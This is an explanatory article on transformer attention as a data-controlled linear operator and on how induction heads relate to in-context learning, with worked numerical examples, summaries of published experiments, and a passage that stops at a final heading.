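# Attention as an input-dependent linear operator, and whether it explains in-context learning through induction heads

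## In-context learning and how it is measured

In-context learning is when a language model uses its prompt to do better on a task or a text while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually continue with the fourth translation. The ability became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

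How a network with fixed weights can adapt in this way is still partly an open question. Some explanations start with attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attention layer multiplies its input by a matrix computed from that same input, so different prompts produce different matrices even though the weights stay the same. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that one kind of attention component, the induction head, may produce most in-context learning. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, which introduced an architecture meant to replace attention, suggested that the input-dependent matrix itself contributes to in-context learning. Judging either idea requires some knowledge of how a transformer works. It also requires choosing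 what to measure, because researchers use "in-context learning" for two different quantities.

### How a transformer predicts text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. In GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 words on average. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers.

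The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the final result into the contributions of individual components, leaving aside some rescaling between layers.

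Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. For each position, it compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. If a position puts a weight of 0.9 on one earlier token, it therefore receives mostly that token's value. A final learned matrix transforms the average into a vector that is added to the residual stream.

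A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows the attention layer. It multiplies the vector at a position by one matrix, typically producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. It processes each position separately, using the same weights. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing and combining information across positions. Because the MLP doesn't move information between positions, information from the examples at the start of a prompt can reach the end only through attention, which makes attention the obvious place to look for in-context learning.

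After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half and 2.30 nats when *p* is one tenth. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and the weights stay fixed afterward.

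### Few-shot prompts

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on prompts of this kind:

```
t.a!b/l e = table
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
c!o.u/n t.r!y =
```

In one task, the model must recover a word that has punctuation marks and spaces inserted between its letters. With 100 solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 66.9% right. On a set of five such word puzzles, performance dropped by half or more with a single example, and the model could rarely do any of them with an instruction but no example. No version of GPT-3 could restore a word spelled backwards, even with more examples.

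These settings are called few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot. In the GPT-3 experiments, "few" typically meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens. None of these settings changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning does so through further training, usually on thousands of labelled examples. When most people speak of in-context learning, they mean few-shot accuracy, which is the share of new queries a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. For example, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) puts ten examples before each query and averages over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each.

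To measure how much the examples help, though, a few-shot score has to be compared with a zero-shot score. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples added about seven points, whereas on the word puzzles they accounted for nearly the whole score. Brown and colleagues also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often grew with model size.

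In-context learning tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, adopt a distinction between extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, and abstractive tasks, where it does not. In one extractive task, the prompt gives the example "foil car purple: foil", and the answer to the query "pen cloud window:" is "pen", the first word of its list. In one abstractive task, the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" and the answer is "Cairo". A mechanism that only copies can produce "pen" but not "Cairo". The distinction is less clear when a task has few possible answers. If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", both labels are already in the prompt, and a model can get some answers right by repeating them. Şahin and colleagues therefore also run their abstractive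 tasks with examples chosen so that none has the same answer as the query.

In the capitals task, the link between Egypt and Cairo has to come from the weights, and the prompt adds only that the user wants capitals. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics paper, uses the term "in-weights learning" for information that training has stored in the weights, and keeps "in-context learning" for information that only the prompt provides. Brown and colleagues also tried something close to the opposite of the capitals task. They told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru", a word they had made up, is a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote about getting one from an uncle and playing it at home.

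Few-shot prompts may teach a model something new, or they may only help it identify which of the many tasks it learned in training the user has in mind. Brown and colleagues left the question open and described a spectrum, from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from nothing. They thought translation must come from training, whereas unscrambling words and using invented words looked more like new learning. A correct answer looks the same in both cases. Searching the training data for the task might not settle the question, because the task might appear there in a quite different format. Even Brown and colleagues, who had assembled the data, could not say for certain that it contained no scrambled words.

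Another approach is to randomise the labels in the examples. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates task recognition, which requires only the general look of the inputs and labels, from task learning, which depends on how each input is paired with its label. Random labels make the pairing uninformative, so any remaining accuracy must come from recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure. Even small models can recognise tasks, and this ability improves little with model size or more examples, while task learning improves markedly with both. On some text tasks random labels hardly reduce accuracy, which suggests that the model is locating a task it already knows rather than learning a new one. The test is imperfect because random labels may also mislead a model that is good at learning from examples, and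 the score then understates how well that model recognises the task.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) tracked the logits across layers. The correct label scored higher than the incorrect ones after only a few layers, but the labels as a group did not score higher than unrelated tokens until much deeper in the network. By this measure, a model ranks "positive" above "negative" well before it ranks sentiment labels above unrelated words. One would expect the opposite order if the model had to recognise the task first.

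### Loss along the context

The second measure is how a model's loss changes with position as it predicts every token of a long document, which avoids having to choose tasks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports this measurement for transformers with a context of 1,024 tokens. The loss fell as a power law in position, so each doubling of the position cut it by about the same proportion. Larger models improved faster over the early tokens. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text token by token and keeps a memory of fixed size, did as well as transformers on early tokens but worse on later ones.

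Part of the fall is a property of language and would appear with any good predictor. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains this using conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token given the *n* tokens before it. This uncertainty shrinks or stays level as *n* grows. Someone who has read a page of a novel can guess the next name better than someone on the first line, because they have met the main characters. The fall in loss therefore includes the effects of topic, style, names and plain repetition, as well as anything one would call a task.

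Olsson and colleagues preferred this broad conception because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, and they accepted as its price that it fails to isolate specific behaviours. They reduced the curve to one number from two positions. Yin and Steinhardt later named it the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L₅₀ is the loss at the 50th token and L₅₀₀ the loss at the 500th, each averaged over many passages (10,000 in both studies). A larger difference means the model gains more from context. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 10% at position 50 and 15% at position 500, the losses are 2.30 and 1.90 nats and the difference is 0.4. The positions are somewhat arbitrary, but by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token passages that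 Olsson and colleagues used.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. Olsson and colleagues write the difference in both orders, in places as the 500th loss minus the 50th, which makes a gain negative. The formula above follows Yin and Steinhardt, and Şahin and colleagues, who make a gain positive. Under either sign the score can mislead because, as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out for a score of this type, a change may come from the loss at either token. A model that gets worse at token 50 and stays the same at token 500 will show a larger gain.

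Olsson and colleagues found that their models' token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before a short window early in training and roughly 0.4 nats after it, then barely changed for the rest of training. The later value was about the same for every model with at least two layers, from tiny ones up to one with 13 billion parameters. This is surprising because larger models are better at most things, and few-shot gains tend to grow with size. Models of different sizes still had nearly the same token-loss difference when Olsson and colleagues compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones.

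Their explanation is that the large models gain their advantage before the measurement begins. A large model predicts better than a small one at every position, but most of its lead appears within the first ten tokens, perhaps because it already has more knowledge of the world and relies less on the text. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in both. Around token 100 the small models improve very slightly more, which Olsson and colleagues interpret as the small models picking up easy information that the large models had used earlier. They add that a reduction of 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so equal reductions need not mean equal ability. This explanation is consistent with what Kaplan and colleagues had seen in the early tokens, though Olsson and colleagues still called the result "strange".

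If it is right, the token-loss difference leaves out the part of the text where model size matters most. A short few-shot prompt also falls within that part, since a list of ten countries with their capitals takes around 40 tokens, including punctuation. Because ordinary documents are so repetitive, the difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 mainly reflects copying, as Şahin and colleagues conclude from their own training runs.

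Either measure can be used to find which parts of a model are responsible for in-context learning. The usual method is ablation, which means disabling a component and recording what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one attention head at a time to zero. In the version they mostly show, later heads keep the attention weights they would have had with the head in place, so the ablation removes the content the head passes on but not its influence on where later heads attend. Yin and Steinhardt instead replace a head's output with its average over their task prompts. A zero may be a value that the rest of the network never received in training, so the damage could come partly from the unfamiliar input. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the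 limitations of such interventions.

The choice of measure affects how an ablation is interpreted. In small models without MLPs, removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues think this is because the removal made the model's ordinary predictions worse, leaving more tokens whose prediction context could improve. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy are largely different from those that matter most for the token-loss difference.

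### The hypothesis in four claims

Poli and colleagues state their part of the hypothesis in one cautious sentence. They call attention "data-controlled" and suggest that this property contributes to in-context learning "together with other mechanisms", citing Olsson and colleagues for the latter. By in-context learning they mean adapting to unseen tasks, which is close to what few-shot accuracy measures. Olsson and colleagues go much further and propose that induction heads might be the mechanism behind the majority of in-context learning in large transformers, but they mean falling loss. An induction head, in its simplest form, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Put together, the two papers suggest a chain of four claims:

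1. Attention is a data-controlled operator: it applies a linear map to its values, and it computes that map from the input.
2. Data control lets a network adapt to its context.
3. Induction heads are the main form that this adaptation takes.
4. Induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

Attention is data-controlled by its formula, so no experiment could overturn the first claim. The second claim, that data control is what allows adaptation, is causal, and one can investigate it by comparing architectures that have data control in different forms or lack it. Even if the second claim is true, heads other than induction heads might do most of the adapting, and the third claim would then be false. The fourth claim is about a share of in-context learning, so the answer may depend on whether in-context learning is measured as the 0.4-nat difference in token loss or as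 the points that examples add to a few-shot score.

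## Attention as a linear operation chosen by its input

Suppose a text has L tokens and the residual stream holds D numbers for each of them. Stacked as rows, these vectors form a table u with L rows and D columns. Poli and colleagues write an attention head as an operation on this table, leaving out the final output matrix:

```
A(u) = softmax( u M_q M_kᵀ uᵀ / √D )
y    = A(u) u M_v
```

M_q, M_k and M_v are learned matrices with D rows and D columns, and the raised T swaps rows and columns. The second line looks like an ordinary linear layer, in which a matrix multiplies an input, except that the matrix A(u) also depends on the input.

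### Building the attention matrix

The tables u M_q, u M_k and u M_v hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The queries times the transposed keys make a table of scores with L rows and L columns. The score s_ij, in row i and column j, is the dot product of query i and key j: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Vectors that point in similar directions score high. Dot products also tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and dividing by √D offsets this. (In practice the divisor uses the length of the head's queries and keys, which is smaller than D.)

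The softmax works on each row separately. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that all weights are positive and each row adds up to one:

```
A_ij = exp(s_ij) / ( exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_iL) )
```

A language model also needs a causal mask, since it could otherwise use the tokens it has to predict. Before the softmax, the mask replaces every score for a later token with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so every entry of A above the diagonal is zero. The first token can then attend only to itself, and its row is always (1, 0, 0, …). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the output of the masked operation at position i as the sum of A_ij v_j over all j up to i, where v_j is the value at position j.

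### What is linear and what is not

A map is linear if doubling the input doubles the output, and if the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Multiplication by a fixed matrix has both properties, so the output is linear in the values when A is held fixed. The values are u times a fixed matrix, so the output is then linear in u as well. When A changes with u, the output is no longer linear in u.

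An example with two tokens shows this. Each token is a single number, all three projections are 1, and there is no mask, so each token's query, key and value equal its number. The input is (0, 1).

- The first token's query is 0, so both its scores are 0 and its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Its output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- The second token scores 1 × 0 = 0 with the first token and 1 × 1 = 1 with itself. The exponentials are 1 and 2.718, which makes the weights 0.269 and 0.731, and the output 0.731.

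Doubling the input to (0, 2) leaves the first token's weights equal, so its output doubles to 1. The second token's score with itself quadruples to 4 because its query and key both double. Its weight on itself becomes 0.982 and its output 1.964. A linear map would have doubled the outputs from (0.5, 0.731) to (1, 1.462), which is also what the old weights would give with the new values. The extra 0.502 in the second output comes from the change in A.

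If the input grows further, to (0, 10), the second token's weight on itself is almost exactly 1. The same head can therefore blend its values or select one, depending on how far apart the scores are. Real transformers rescale each vector before attention, so this doubling would have little effect. But a change in a vector's direction alters the scores in the same way.

### Where a head draws from and what it moves

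A complete head multiplies the result by an output matrix, M_o, before adding it to the residual stream:

```
head(u) = A(u) u (M_v M_o)
```

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this form to reverse-engineer small transformers that have attention but no MLPs. M_q and M_k matter only through their product M_q M_kᵀ, which determines A. The paper calls this product the query-key (QK) circuit. Likewise, M_v and M_o matter only through M_v M_o, the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what a token contributes once another token attends to it. A multiplies the table from the left, mixing its rows (positions), and M_v M_o multiplies it from the right, mixing its columns (features). The two operations don't interfere with each other, so one can study where a head gets information separately from what it does with that information.

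Separating the QK and OV circuits causes errors that Elhage and colleagues found in trained one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A single head can't avoid these errors, because "keep" contributes the same thing whichever token attends to it.

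Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, write the same structure as one large matrix. If all the numbers in u form a single long vector, a head multiplies that vector by A ⊗ (M_v M_o)ᵀ. Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, a grid of copies of the second matrix, each scaled by one entry of the first. Maps of this form are a tiny subset of the possible linear maps. For 2,048 tokens of 12,288 numbers each, as in the largest GPT-3, an arbitrary linear map on the whole table would have about 633 trillion free entries. A head's map depends only on the 4.2 million entries of A, about half of them zero under the mask, and on one OV matrix that all pairs of positions share. A layer with several heads adds together one such term per head, each with its own A and OV matrix.

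A single softmax head can also only average its values, because its weights are positive and add up to one. In the example above, its output had to lie between the values 0 and 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly also can't count. If a prompt contains three reviews labelled "positive" and one labelled "negative", and the labels have values +1 and −1, a head that weights the four labels equally returns 0.5. It also returns 0.5 for six positive and two negative labels, because its output depends on the proportion of positive labels and not on the number of examples. Even when a head has nothing useful to move, its weights must still add up to one, so it has to attend to some tokens. Several heads together are less restricted, since one OV matrix can reverse the sign of another and the layer can then take the difference between two averages.

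### Freezing the attention weights

The linear part of attention is useful for analysis. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which we run a model twice on the same text. We record every head's attention matrix on the first run, then use the recorded matrices on the second run instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore the rescaling between them, every remaining step is a sum or a multiplication by a fixed matrix. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and each logit is exactly a sum of contributions, one from each token in the text.

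The division is exact only for the text that produced the recorded weights. In the two-token example, freezing correctly splits the output 0.731 into 0.269 × 0 and 0.731 × 1. But if the input is doubled, the frozen weights predict an output of 1.462, while the actual output is 1.964. Freezing also doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do. The ablations by Olsson and colleagues that hold later heads' attention weights fixed have the same limitation, which matters for induction heads because they depend on one head's output entering another head's keys.

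### Where "data-controlled" comes from

Poli and colleagues describe attention as a family of linear operators, where the input determines which one applies. They call such an operator data-controlled, meaning that it produces the output y through a linear transformation that is "nonlinearly defined by u", the input. A single layer with fixed weights can therefore apply a different linear map for each attention matrix it can produce.

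Poli and colleagues conjecture that data control helps "certain operators" to learn in context. The idea is appealing because a fixed matrix would mix the tokens of a prompt listing countries and capitals in the same way as those of a prompt of film reviews. The first examples in a prompt could not change how the layer combines later tokens. Data control lets them do so without any change to the weights. The paper lists data control as one of three properties correlated with attention's performance. The other two are that the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text, and that any position can draw on any other unless a mask forbids it. On a web page introducing the work, Poli and colleagues go further, writing that "without data-control, any kind of in-context learning becomes much more challenging". They say this became apparent from training a variety of attention-based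 models, but give no figures with the claim.

The term is older and comes from work on a different kind of network. In *Dissecting Neural ODEs*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) studied networks that replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. The input is the starting point z(0), and the equation moves it continuously to the output z(1). In one dimension, such a network cannot learn even the simple map from x to −x, because the path from 1 to −1 would have to cross the path from −1 to 1, and two solutions of the same equation can't pass through the same point at the same time.

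Their remedy was to let the equation itself depend on the input:

```
dz/ds = −θ (z + x),   z(0) = x
```

The solution at s = 1 is −x + 2x e^(−θ). With θ = 5 and x = 1 this is −0.987, and it approaches −1 as θ grows. The paths can now cross because each input follows its own equation. Massaroli and colleagues called this conditioning data-control, and described the network as learning a family of vector fields instead of a single one. Poli and colleagues applied the same idea of a family indexed by the input to linear operators. The later conjecture about in-context learning uses vocabulary from the 2020 result, but that result is not evidence for the conjecture because it concerns which functions a network can represent.

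### Is every function data-controlled?

A convolution with fixed filters falls outside the definition. It computes each output as a weighted sum of inputs, with weights that depend only on distance: y_t = h_0 u_t + h_1 u_(t−1) + …. In matrix form, every diagonal holds a single repeated number, and the matrix is the same for every text. Such a layer can fetch the token three places back, but it cannot fetch the capital of Greece when its position varies from prompt to prompt.

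A layer of ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero, is harder to exclude because it fits the wording of the definition. Its output is W₂ G(x) W₁ x, where G(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Once the input has determined which units are active, the layer is linear. For example, two units can compute the absolute value of a number by multiplying positive inputs by 1 and negative inputs by −1. The multiplier depends on the input, just as A does. If the layer has no bias terms, doubling the input leaves the same units active and doubles the output, so by that test the layer is closer to linear than attention is.

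Entire language models also become linear for a given text if we treat suitable terms inside the network as constants. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. For each text, it computes a set of matrices that reproduces the model's final output vector when it multiplies the input vectors. The spread of the errors was about a millionth of the spread of the output. These models contain MLPs and rescaling steps as well as attention, so becoming linear in this way is not unique to attention.

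The objection can go all the way. For any function f and any input vector x other than zero,

```
f(x) = [ f(x) xᵀ / (xᵀ x) ] x
```

The part in brackets is a matrix that depends on x, and xᵀx cancels when the matrix multiplies x. For example, the function that squares each number sends (1, 2) to (1, 4). The matrix in brackets then has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.8, 1.6), and multiplying (1, 2) by it gives (1, 4). The diagonal matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal also gives (1, 4), but it doesn't mix the two numbers. The function alone therefore doesn't determine the matrix.

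Control engineers rely on such rewritings to steer nonlinear systems with methods made for linear ones. *Numerical Solutions for Stochastic Continuous-time Algebraic Riccati Equations* (2024) says the idea is to "simply hide nonlinearity" in matrices that depend on the system's state. Engineers freeze the matrices at the current state and solve the resulting linear problem, which gives a suboptimal solution. *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the form A(x)x exists under regularity conditions and is not unique above one dimension. Engineers benefit from being able to choose among these forms. But almost every function can be written this way, so data control can't explain why one kind of network is good at in-context learning.

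### Restrictions that give the idea content

*STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Hyena*, gives a broader account that accepts most of this. It defines a class of "linear input-varying" operators, in which output i is the sum of T_ij(x) x_j over all positions j. The class includes attention, convolutions and layers that treat each position separately, for which T_ij is zero unless i equals j. Because the class is so broad, we learn little about a layer from its membership. *STAR* uses the class as a search space for new architectures and distinguishes its members by the structure of T and by how the layer computes T's entries. Applying this approach to attention identifies three restrictions.

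Attention's matrix mixes positions, so it can bring information from an example to the query that follows. A ReLU layer can't do this, however strongly its active units depend on the input, because it acts on each position separately.

The weights also come from comparing pairs of positions. Each score depends only on the vectors at i and j, and the same rule applies to every pair, so a token can attend to a match wherever it occurs, which a fixed convolution cannot do. The restriction also rules out the trivial identity, whose matrix can be written down only if f(x) is already known, whereas a head computes A from queries and keys without using the values.

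Lastly, the number of parameters does not depend on the length of the text, because the same M_q and M_k are used to compare every pair of tokens. A layer could instead produce the mixing matrix A in the most general linear way, with a separate weight from every input number to every entry of A. At GPT-3's dimensions, that layer would need around 100 trillion weights, and it would have no weights for a text one token longer than it was built for.

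Position mixing and length-independent parameters roughly correspond to the other two properties Poli and colleagues list, so they never proposed data control as the full explanation. Pairwise comparison is narrower than data control. Hyena, for instance, gets its matrix implicitly from gates and convolutions, without computing a table of scores. If in-context learning turned out to depend on pairwise comparison, the conjecture would be right about attention, but for a more specific reason than the one proposed.

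### Holding the matrix fixed

Two groups have tested what a transformer loses when its attention matrix stops depending on the input. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained one model whose query and key matrices kept their random starting values. This model's attention weights still vary with the input, but training cannot directly adjust the rule for comparing tokens. In another model, called MixiT, they replaced A with a random mixing matrix that stayed the same for every text.

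One task gave the model up to 30 key-value pairs and then asked for the value paired with one of the keys. The ordinary transformer got 100% right, the model with random queries and keys 97.0%, and MixiT 11.2%. On a task that requires several such lookups in a row, the scores were 99.99%, 96.7% and 48.6%, in the same order. Losses on Wikipedia text were 2.78, 3.07 and 3.73 nats. But MixiT matched or beat the ordinary transformer at adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance, and judging whether a review is positive. Input-dependent weights seem to matter most when the model has to find something at an unpredictable place in the prompt, and training the comparison rule seems to matter much less than having one.

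However, MixiT also differs from the other models in other ways. Its matrix can contain negative numbers, it has no softmax, and it encodes positions differently. A random matrix is also a weak baseline, since a fixed matrix learned in training might do better.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) ran that stronger comparison in *Deconstructing Attention*. They trained models of about 500 million parameters, changing how every layer sets its attention weights. Two versions compute queries and keys from a fixed source, either random vectors or a single passage of text, so training can change the attention matrix but the input cannot. The table gives average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better.

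| Source of the weights | Seven tasks | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 51.9% | 22.9% | 38.1 |
| Pairwise scores, approximate softmax | 50.2% | 18.5% | 47.9 |
| Fixed, from random vectors | 48.0% | 1.3% | 84.8 |
| Fixed, from one passage | 50.0% | 1.4% | 79.1 |
| Input's starting token vectors | 49.4% | 3.3% | 79.9 |
| Each position scored alone | 39.3% | 0.0% | about 90,000 |
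| No mixing of positions | 40.0% | 0.0% | 993.5 |

Xue and colleagues stress that the models with fixed weights keep over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on the seven tasks. That percentage overstates their performance, because random guessing already scores 39.9%. Standard attention scores 12 points above guessing, and the two fixed versions score about 8 and 10 points above it. Without data control, the models therefore keep most of the ability these tasks measure, but they lose almost all their accuracy on LAMBADA. None of the tasks included worked examples, so the results concern the use of context in general and don't directly test few-shot learning.

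Not every layer needs input-dependent attention weights. When Xue and colleagues alternated fixed-weight layers with standard ones, LAMBADA accuracy recovered to 22.0% with weights fixed from random vectors and 20.3% with weights fixed from the passage. With random vectors, accuracy fell to zero when only the last layer, or only the first and last, kept standard attention.

Training seems to have failed for the version that scores each position alone. Its perplexity is far worse than that of a model with no mixing at all, and its internal scores grew past 1,000 in the last layers. In alternation with standard layers, the same mechanism slightly outperformed the standard model. The version is therefore probably not a clean test of pairwise comparison, even though its weights depend on the input and it never compares a query with another token's key. The approximate softmax provides better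 support for pairwise comparison, because it changes the exact formula but keeps the comparison, and retains most of the LAMBADA score.

The 3.3% result is the hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the conjecture. That model's attention weights vary with the input and come from comparing pairs of tokens, but every layer computes its queries and keys from the tokens' starting vectors, before earlier layers have added anything. The model does hardly better on LAMBADA than one whose weights don't depend on the input. A head that compares only starting vectors can find an earlier copy of the current word, but it can't pick out the position just after that copy, because the vector there contains no information about what came before it.

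## How an induction head works

In the text "cat sat mat cat", an induction head should promote "sat" as the next word, because "sat" followed the first "cat". Attending from the second "cat" to the first would only copy "cat" again, so the head has to attend to "sat", even though "sat" doesn't resemble the query. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers do this with two heads in different layers, and they named the later one an induction head.

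### Two heads on four words

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the position before and copies that position's word vector into a part of the residual stream that the words' own vectors don't use. Suppose the vectors are cat = (1, 0, 0), sat = (0, 1, 0) and mat = (0, 0, 1). After this head runs, each position holds six numbers, three for its own word and three for the preceding word. Position 2 holds (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which marks it as "sat, preceded by cat".

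The induction head computes its queries from the first three numbers and its keys from the last three. Suppose its learned matrices give a match a score of 5 and everything else a score of 0. From the last "cat", the scores and weights are:

| Position | Word | Preceding word | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | sat | cat | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | mat | sat | 0 | 0.007 |
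| 4 | cat | mat | 0 | 0.007 |

The exponential of 5 is 148.4 and that of 0 is 1, so the weight on "sat" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3) = 0.98. The value at position 2 contains information about "sat", though the key does not. If the head's OV circuit multiplies the own-word numbers by 4 and adds them to the logits, "sat" gains 3.92, "cat" 0.05 and "mat" 0.03. If the vocabulary had no other words and nothing else contributed to the logits, the model would give "sat" a probability of 96%.

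The causal mask lets the token at position 1 attend only to itself, so a previous-token head would mark the first "cat" as preceded by "cat". Adding a special token at the start of the text avoids this. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied also attend to this start token when the current word has no earlier occurrence, and then they have no effect.

A score of 5 is enough for four words but not for a long document, because the small weights on the other tokens add up. In a text of 500 tokens with one match, a score of 5 would put only 23% of the attention on the right token. Keeping the weight at 0.98 over 2,048 tokens requires a score of about 11.5.

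### Composition through keys and through queries

In operator terms, the first layer's output changes the matrix that the second layer computes. Let A₁ be the attention matrix of the previous-token head and W₁ its OV matrix. The second layer receives the first layer's output added to the original input, and computes its own attention matrix from the sum (the scaling and the mask are left out here):

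```
u' = u + A₁ u W₁
A₂ = softmax( u' M_q M_kᵀ u'ᵀ )
```

Multiplying out the scores gives four terms, depending on whether the query and the key each come from u or from the first head's output. An induction head relies on the term in which the query comes from u and the key from the first head. Since row j of A₁u is the vector of the token before j, this term is

```
s_ij = u_i W u_(j−1)ᵀ,   where W = M_q M_kᵀ W₁ᵀ
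```

If W gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, position i attends to every position that comes right after a copy of the token at i. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, or composition through keys.

Heads can also compose through values, which has a much weaker effect. If A₂ did not depend on the first head, the later head would only pass on what the earlier one had gathered, and the combined attention matrix would be the product A₂A₁. Such products contributed little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. They first reported that the model's only significant composition was through keys, with a single previous-token head. After fixing a bug in their software, they added that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

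The previous-token head in the first layer can use the same attention matrix for every text, since it only shifts everything by one place. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs can implement the basic induction head. In that construction, the first layer doesn't need to compare queries with keys, and the second doesn't need any information about position. The circuit therefore requires data control only in the second layer, where it is applied to vectors that the first layer has already changed.

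A model that computes every attention matrix from the starting vectors cannot compose heads through keys. This would explain why such models did not work well on LAMBADA in Xue and colleagues' experiments, while models that alternated fixed and standard layers did. They did not check whether the successful models contained induction heads, so the results are only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

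GPT-2 seems to have another version of the circuit, which composes through queries. According to Olsson and colleagues, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their positions. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. On "cat sat mat cat", the earlier head would fetch "position 1" to the last "cat", and the later head would attend to position 2. This only works if the residual stream contains information about position. GPT-2 adds this information to the residual stream, but the models Olsson and colleagues trained do not. Neither do models with the popular rotary encoding, which uses position only when comparing queries with keys.

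### Testing a head for copying

An induction head also has to promote the token it attends to, and its OV circuit determines whether it does. The full circuit, from input tokens to output logits, is a square matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues use its eigenvalues to test for this copying. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix M if M rescales some nonzero vector v by λ, so that Mv = λv. A positive λ here means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. Elhage and colleagues then divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

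The test can't prove that a head copies every token. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the −1 on its diagonal means that the second token lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Copying is also common even without induction heads, as 10 of 12 heads passed the test in a one-layer model, which has none.

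Induction heads differ from other copying heads in their matching matrix W, which Elhage and colleagues tested in the same way. All the induction heads in their two-layer model scored near the maximum for both matching and copying. These heads had been selected for how strongly they read from the previous-token head, which guaranteed some link with W, but a strong link could equally have had negative eigenvalues.

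### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

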